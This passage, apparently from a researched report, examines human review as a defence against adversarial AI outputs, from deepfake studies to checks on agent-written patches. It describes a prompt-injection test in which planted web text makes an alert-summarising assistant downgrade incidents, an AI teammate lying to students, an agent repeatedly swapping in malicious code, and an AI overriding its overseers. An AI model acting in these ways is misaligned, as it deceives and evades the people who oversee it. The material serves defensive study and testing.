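A human and an AI together can also outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could revise a language model's ordering decisions scored about 10% higher than either the model alone or people working without it, whichever did better. Both the model and the people also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm. But the experiment had no attacker changing customer demand to defeat the team.

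### Deepfakes, where people and machines err differently

A deepfake is a video, image or recording that software has fabricated or altered to look real. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes two online studies with 15,016 participants. In one, participants judged whether a video was a deepfake and gave their confidence, then saw a leading detection model's prediction and could revise their answer. People and the model were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. The paper reports that people who saw the prediction did better than people or the model alone, although wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

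*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports accuracy of 66% for people, 65% for the model and 73% for people with the model's help. But the 65% appears to come from a different set of videos. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes it as the model's estimated accuracy on held-out data, whereas *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses 54 of the study's videos, gives the model's accuracy as 78%. Compared with that 78%, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone. The two papers may not use exactly the same videos and participants, but the claim that people with the model's help beat both people alone and the model alone depends on whether 65% or 78% is the right comparison.

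*Is this real?* found that software was excellent at telling real face images from fake ones, while people did no better than chance and tended to accept fakes as real. For videos, people were more accurate than the software, which tended to classify real videos as fake. A hybrid defence could therefore give more weight to the software for images and to people for videos. But if an attacker can fool the image software, the only remaining check would be human reviewers, who did no better than chance on images.

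None of these deepfake makers adapted to the people and the model that checked their work. Fan and colleagues studied an attacker who adapts to a person's trust, but only in simulation. The closest experiment with people is the trivia game in which an AI teammate chose when to lie to students. That attack targeted the team's adviser, and there was no separate detection tool. There seems to be no published experiment in which an adversary adapts to a human reviewer and an independent machine check at the same time.

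### Measures that protect the reviewer

The measures below come partly from the security literature and partly from the cases.

| Measure | Route it mainly blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's verdict | Corrupted advice | Reviewers must examine items without help first |
| Checking a separate source | Deception and corrupted advice | Time, and some items have no other source |
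| Running suspect code in isolation | Deception | Equipment and skill |
| Verifying identities | Social pressure from invented people | Shuts out people with good reason to stay anonymous |
| A second reviewer | Any route that works on only one person | Roughly twice the labour |
| Limits on volume | Exhaustion | Genuine items wait or never arrive |
| Protection from harassment | Social pressure | Contributors have no named person to question |
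| Training and simulated attacks | Deception and social pressure | Staff time, and possibly more false alarms |

Ditz and colleagues recommend what they call a minimal set of measures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about a system's components, training, and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Most of these protect the equipment rather than the reviewer's judgement.

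#### Judging before seeing the verdict

The deepfake study shows how to arrange this, since participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's prediction. Recording the reviewer's judgement first stops the machine from anchoring it, and shows which items the reviewer and the machine would each have missed alone. The reviewer can still change a correct answer after seeing the prediction. An organisation can prevent that by holding any item that either the reviewer or the machine rejects until someone has looked at further evidence. *Beyond AI advice* goes further, arguing for combining independent human and machine judgements instead of giving people AI advice at all.

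This measure cannot help with items that compromised software has placed too low in the queue for reviewers to reach, so reviewers also need to check some items picked at random.

#### Separate sources and isolation

A separate source helps if the adversary doesn't control it and it doesn't inherit the first source's mistakes. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) suggests several ways to get one when an AI agent has written a software patch. A reviewer can run tests that existed before the patch, use analysis tools the agent did not write or modify, or have an independently managed team or model try to prove the patch wrong. The agent should also have no control over the logs or the approval rules. Dykstra warns that two models with the same instructions, tools and data are redundant but not truly independent.

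He derives this advice from security principles, not from experiments. The XZ case gives it some support, because a login delay exposed the backdoor after the attacker had gained the maintainer's trust.

Running suspect code in isolation, as Demir did, is one way to consult a separate source. A clean run is weaker evidence than a bad one, since malicious code may stay dormant until it reaches its intended target. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) lists isolation among its recommended controls but does not measure its effect.

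#### Identities and second reviewers

Identity checks would make it harder to invent an engineer who vouches for malicious code. They show who is speaking but not whether that person is honest, and they fail if an attacker takes over a genuine account. In an example from Ditz and colleagues, a doctor gives away a password in response to an email that seems to come from the clinic's IT support. The attacker can then log in as the doctor, and the system records whatever the attacker does as the doctor's work.

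A second reviewer helps most if they don't see the first verdict. The work on human and AI teams cites an older finding that social influence makes people's judgements more alike and can reduce a group's accuracy. Similarly, in the recent debate experiment, combining separate judgements improved accuracy but group discussion did not. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches requires separate verification. But if the second reviewer knows that a respected colleague has approved the item, an attacker who persuaded the first reviewer will find it easier to persuade the second.

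#### Volume limits and harassment

Ditz and colleagues describe how computer networks cope with floods by monitoring traffic, trying to separate genuine users from bots, and restricting what each user can do. The same approach could protect reviewers, but limits per sender depend on knowing who the senders are. In the earlier flood example, a cap of five items per sender would force the adversary to spread its 320 decoys over 64 accounts, but software can easily run that many.

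Limits also help because they give reviewers time. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people who had more time to decide could verify an AI's suggestions and were more accurate, while people under tight deadlines tended to follow the AI.

Ditz and colleagues recommend countering threats with agreed procedures for reporting attempted coercion, secure channels for whistleblowers, and practice in working under stress. To counter bribery, they also recommend clear rules on conflicts of interest and a duty to disclose them. A maintainer of a volunteer project may have no employer to provide any of this, but the project can at least publish decisions in the team's name and let a reviewer pass a dispute that has become personal to someone else.

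Nobody appears to have run controlled tests of identity checks, volume limits or protection from harassment as defences for people who review AI outputs. These precautions are sensible, and some are cheap, but the number of false approvals they prevent is still unknown.

#### Training and simulated attacks

More evidence supports training, mostly from studies of deepfakes. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 videos from each of two collections, then judge the same videos again after corrective feedback. On one collection, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.2%. People accepted fewer fakes and did not reject more real videos. But participants may have remembered some of the videos, so the result doesn't show how well they would do on new fakes.

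*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that training people on the flaws of particular image generators worked better than general training. The researchers tested people again five months later to see what they had retained. But the attacker chooses the generator, so a team that has learned one generator's flaws may do very well in its own tests and much worse once an attacker switches to another.

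Test scores can also overstate how well reviewers detect fakes, because participants know that some of the items are fake. *Diverse Misinformation* found that people who had not been told to look for deepfakes were right 51% of the time, 15 points lower than people in the earlier study, who had been told. The studies differed in other ways, so the warning may not explain the whole gap. Still, most reviewers see mostly harmless items and have little reason to expect the next one to be fake.

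Simulated attacks during ordinary work train staff and test them at the same time. Ditz and colleagues suggest fake phishing campaigns and role-play in which staff practise recognising and reporting impersonation. An organisation could extend these exercises to include an AI tool that deliberately gives a wrong verdict, or someone posing as a user who presses for approval. However, frequent or unfair exercises might teach staff to distrust genuine requests.

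### Testing human review as a security control

In penetration testing, a company hires people to try to break into its network to find out whether it is secure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that testers of AI systems should also count it as a break-in if they make the system defeat its own purpose, even if they haven't stolen a password or taken over a computer. They also argue that human reviews should be "evaluated as security controls, not assumed to be sufficient".

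Their example is an AI assistant that summarises security alerts for analysts. The testers first state what must not happen, such as the assistant downgrading a serious incident without good evidence and an analyst's confirmation. They then define what an outside attacker could realistically influence. Here, the attacker has no login but can put text into web pages or records that the assistant reads. The testers run an alert without hostile text to confirm that the assistant handles it correctly, then run the same alert with the text added. Because the assistant's output varies, they repeat this many times and report how often it fails.

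The example does not measure the analysts, which the paper lists as a problem for future research, but the paper does say what such a test would have to take into account. Analysts are a stronger check when they have independent evidence, know where the information came from, and have enough time and the authority to disagree. A confirmation button adds little if the assistant selects, ranks and summarises everything the analyst sees.

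A test could fill that gap by randomly assigning analysts to work without the assistant, with an uncompromised assistant or with a compromised one, and counting how many serious incidents they close by mistake. The testers would revise the attack after each round, as a real adversary would. They would also record false alarms and time spent, since analysts could otherwise pass by escalating everything.

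If analysts stopped all 300 test attacks, the testers could be fairly confident that the miss rate was below about 1%, but only for attacks like those. Allahbakhsh and colleagues make the same point about penetration tests in general, and add that a result can go out of date when someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools. They propose a testing method and illustrate it with one hypothetical case, but they don't show that such tests reduce successful attacks. Testing is justified even without that evidence, because an organisation that has never tested its reviewers under attack has no basis for claiming that they would stop an attack.

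### What makes an approval mean something

Dykstra, of the American research company RTX BBN Technologies, makes a related argument about the approval itself. In one of his examples, an AI agent finds a security flaw, writes a patch and tests for it, and describes the result to a human reviewer. All the tests pass, but they may cover only the behaviour the agent thought of, and the description may leave out whatever would have worried the reviewer.

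A reviewer in this position can click "approve" or "reject" but has no particular reason to reject. Dykstra calls such oversight "an accountability ritual rather than a security mechanism" and the reviewer a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a decision without being able to understand or challenge it. An approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has evidence they can inspect, enough time, and the authority to refuse.

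One way to judge the evidence for a patch is to consider how different it would look if the patch were faulty. The reviewer sees the same green tick whether the patch passed the agent's own tests or independent ones, but one pass can be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of patches are faulty. If the agent's own tests pass 99% of good patches and 95% of faulty ones, a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 2% to 1.9%. If independent tests pass 95% of good patches and 30% of faulty ones, a pass lowers it to about 0.6%.

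Dykstra proposes two measurements that an auditor could make. "Evidence linkage" measures whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence someone can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. "Invalidation latency" is the time a system takes to detect that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, for example after an auditor changes a setting or removes a source of data. Invalidation latency matters for code review because an approval applies to one version of the code. The agent in the British test kept replacing its malicious code, so it could easily have got that code into a project that let an old approval carry over to a changed version.

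More evidence can also make review worse. A reviewer who receives every log and test result may not have time to find the one that matters, and an attacker could add to the volume. Dykstra accepts this and recommends giving each role only the evidence it needs for its decision. He also wants a visible list of what remains untested, which at least gives a reviewer something specific to ask about. His proposals are a framework without trial results, and he says that protecting the evidence itself from attack is an open problem.

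### The price of more checking

Every added check slows work down. Ten extra minutes on each of 200 items a day adds more than 33 hours of labour, the work of about four full-time reviewers. Delay also creates a security risk when the waiting item is a fix for a known flaw, and a reviewer under pressure to clear a backlog may check less carefully than before.

If the strictest checks are saved for the riskiest items, an attacker can make a harmful item look routine, much as the XZ attacker began with small, harmless changes. Random strict checks on supposedly low-risk items would limit this. If one in ten of these items gets a strict check, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of facing at least one. That deters an attacker only if getting caught once has consequences for later attempts.

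Additional reviewers may also use the same AI tool and be misled by the same faults. In this invented example, the tool misses 10% of attacks. After seeing the tool's verdict, a reviewer misses 60% of the attacks it wrongly cleared and 2% of those it flagged.

| Reviewers using the same tool | Attacks all of them miss, if the tool misses 10% | Attacks all of them miss, if the attacker can always fool the tool |
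|---|---|---|
| One | 7.8% | 60% |
| Two | 3.6% | 36% |
| Three | 2.2% | 22% |

If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, together they would miss 0.6%. Because they share a tool, they miss six times as much, even though they never speak to each other. Giving one of them a different tool, or none, may help more than hiring a third reviewer.

### Barriers where harm cannot be undone

The last objection is that vigilance is the wrong kind of defence for some decisions. A reviewer who misses 1% of 1,000 harmful requests lets ten through. That may be tolerable if someone can reverse each one within the hour, but not if each wipes the only copy of a hospital's records. A technical barrier, such as withholding the permission to delete records, doesn't depend on a reviewer who may be tired or feel guilty about keeping people waiting.

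Dykstra proposes that people decide in advance which actions an AI system may take alone, which need review first, and which it may never take. A system that defends a network could briefly block a suspicious computer on its own, because the block is easy to reverse, but it would need an operator to confirm a lasting change to the network's rules. For software that controls insulin delivery, he suggests that AI could search for security flaws automatically, while decisions to release an update that affects treatment would be made separately. The AI system must not be able to change its own permissions.

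Barriers stop only what their designers anticipated, and a strict one can block an urgent, legitimate action. Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI system which gains privileges similar to its overseers' could override their interventions. Someone must also be able to lift a barrier in an emergency, and an adversary who cannot break through can try to deceive or pressure that person.
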